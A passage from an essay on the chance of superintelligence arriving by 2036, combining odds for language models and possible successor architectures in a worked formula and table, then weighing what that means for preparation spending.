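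Neither choice is obviously right. The longer period includes many decades when nobody was trying to build thinking machines, so the shorter one seems a better guide to the present. But a sceptic could reply that inventors promised to transform the world throughout those 300 years, and most of them didn't. A low starting point is a reason to ask for strong evidence, but it can't replace examining the evidence we have. The superforecasters of 2022 presumably also thought it was an extraordinary claim that a machine would win olympiad gold within three years.

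### Slower is not the same as later than 2036

Williams divides the enthusiasts' position into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after. Responsible scepticism, in Williams's sense, disputes the speed and scale of these changes but not their direction.

Scepticism about the speed of progress is the most defensible kind, since it doesn't depend on models failing at something they may soon learn to do. But it is less useful for ruling out a date. If an enthusiast expects superintelligence in two years and it takes eight, the sceptic was right about the speed, but superintelligence still arrives before 2036. To miss that deadline, it would have to take more than five times as long as the enthusiast expected.

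The third claim is also irrelevant to the deadline. A superintelligence could exist in 2035 while hospitals, courts and building sites carried on much as before. Arguments about slow adoption are among the sceptics' best, but they concern what happens after a superintelligence exists.

### Putting the chances together

A sceptic can turn all this into a single number with a short sum:

chance = q + (1 − q) × r × s

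Here q is the chance that language models become superintelligent by the end of 2036. If they don't, r is the chance that someone finds a successor architecture that could, and s is the chance that companies then develop and scale it up in time.

Someone who strongly doubts language models might set q at 0.1, r at 0.4 and s at 0.5. That value of r is a little below Scott Alexander's 53% for an advance as important as the transformer. The chance of superintelligence by 2036 is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 28%.

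These inputs are only illustrative, but they make the sceptic 90% confident that language models won't be superintelligent by 2036, and only 72% confident that nothing will. It is easy to confuse these two conclusions. Almost all the usual sceptical arguments are about q.

Other views give very different totals:

| View | q | r | s | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models won't do it, and neither will anything else soon | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 5% |
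| The example above | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 28% |
| Language models won't do it, but a successor probably will | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 52% |
| Language models will probably do it | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 81% |
| Language models probably won't, but a successor almost certainly will | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 83% |

A sceptic needs more than pessimism about language models to put the chance of superintelligence within ten years below 5%. Someone who gives language models a 2% chance, and thinks there is a 40% chance that a successor will be found, must also put the chance of scaling up that successor in time below 8%. That is hard to justify when companies already have huge data centres and would have strong reasons to use them.

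A sceptic also has to allow for the argument being wrong. Suppose an argument puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 1%, and you are 90% sure it is sound. If it isn't, you think the chance is 50%. Your overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 6%. To stay below 5%, you would have to be about 92% sure of the argument. Several confident arguments about what language models could never do have failed since 2025, so few people are entitled to that much confidence in a new one.

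It is also hard to justify a probability above 80%. That would require being fairly sure that language models will suffice, or nearly certain that a successor will appear and mature within ten years. For language models to suffice, they would have to learn to choose good research questions, form useful concepts and work well in fields where feedback is slow. Nobody has yet shown a successor that does research better than a language model. The forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 argue that language models will suffice, but their argument depends heavily on continued progress at one company.

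The sum leaves out events such as a war, a ban or a long agreed pause, which could lower every term. It also leaves out the possibility that the terms rise and fall together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will greatly speed up research. If it does, r is 0.7 and s is 0.8, and if it doesn't, they are 0.1 and 0.2. Their averages are still 0.4 and 0.5, but the total rises from 28% to 36%, because the successor is most likely to be found in the same circumstances in which companies can scale it up quickly.

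### Preparing for something that probably won't happen

An event with a 28% chance probably won't happen, but it would still be foolish to ignore it, just as people insure their houses even though most of them don't expect a fire.

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of harm if superintelligence arrived by 2036 and would otherwise be useless. The spending is worthwhile at any chance above 5%. At 28% the expected benefit is $5.6 billion, but at 2% it is $400 million, so a sceptic that confident would be right to refuse. More expensive measures need a higher chance to justify them. A forecast therefore affects how much to prepare and in what way, even if it doesn't settle whether to prepare at all.

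Williams thinks responsible sceptics must accept that the enthusiasts might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Benson-Tilsen goes much further, in that he thinks AGI is probably decades away but still wants everyone to stop trying to build it. He thinks it could kill everyone, and that even about a one-in-a-thousand chance of that would be far too high.

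He also warns against preparing only for the likeliest date. If every funder pays for whatever seems most useful within ten years, a project that would take thirty gets nothing, even when everyone agrees that AGI is quite possibly thirty years away. He wants some people to work on what would help if AGI comes within ten years, and others on what would help if it takes twenty or fifty.
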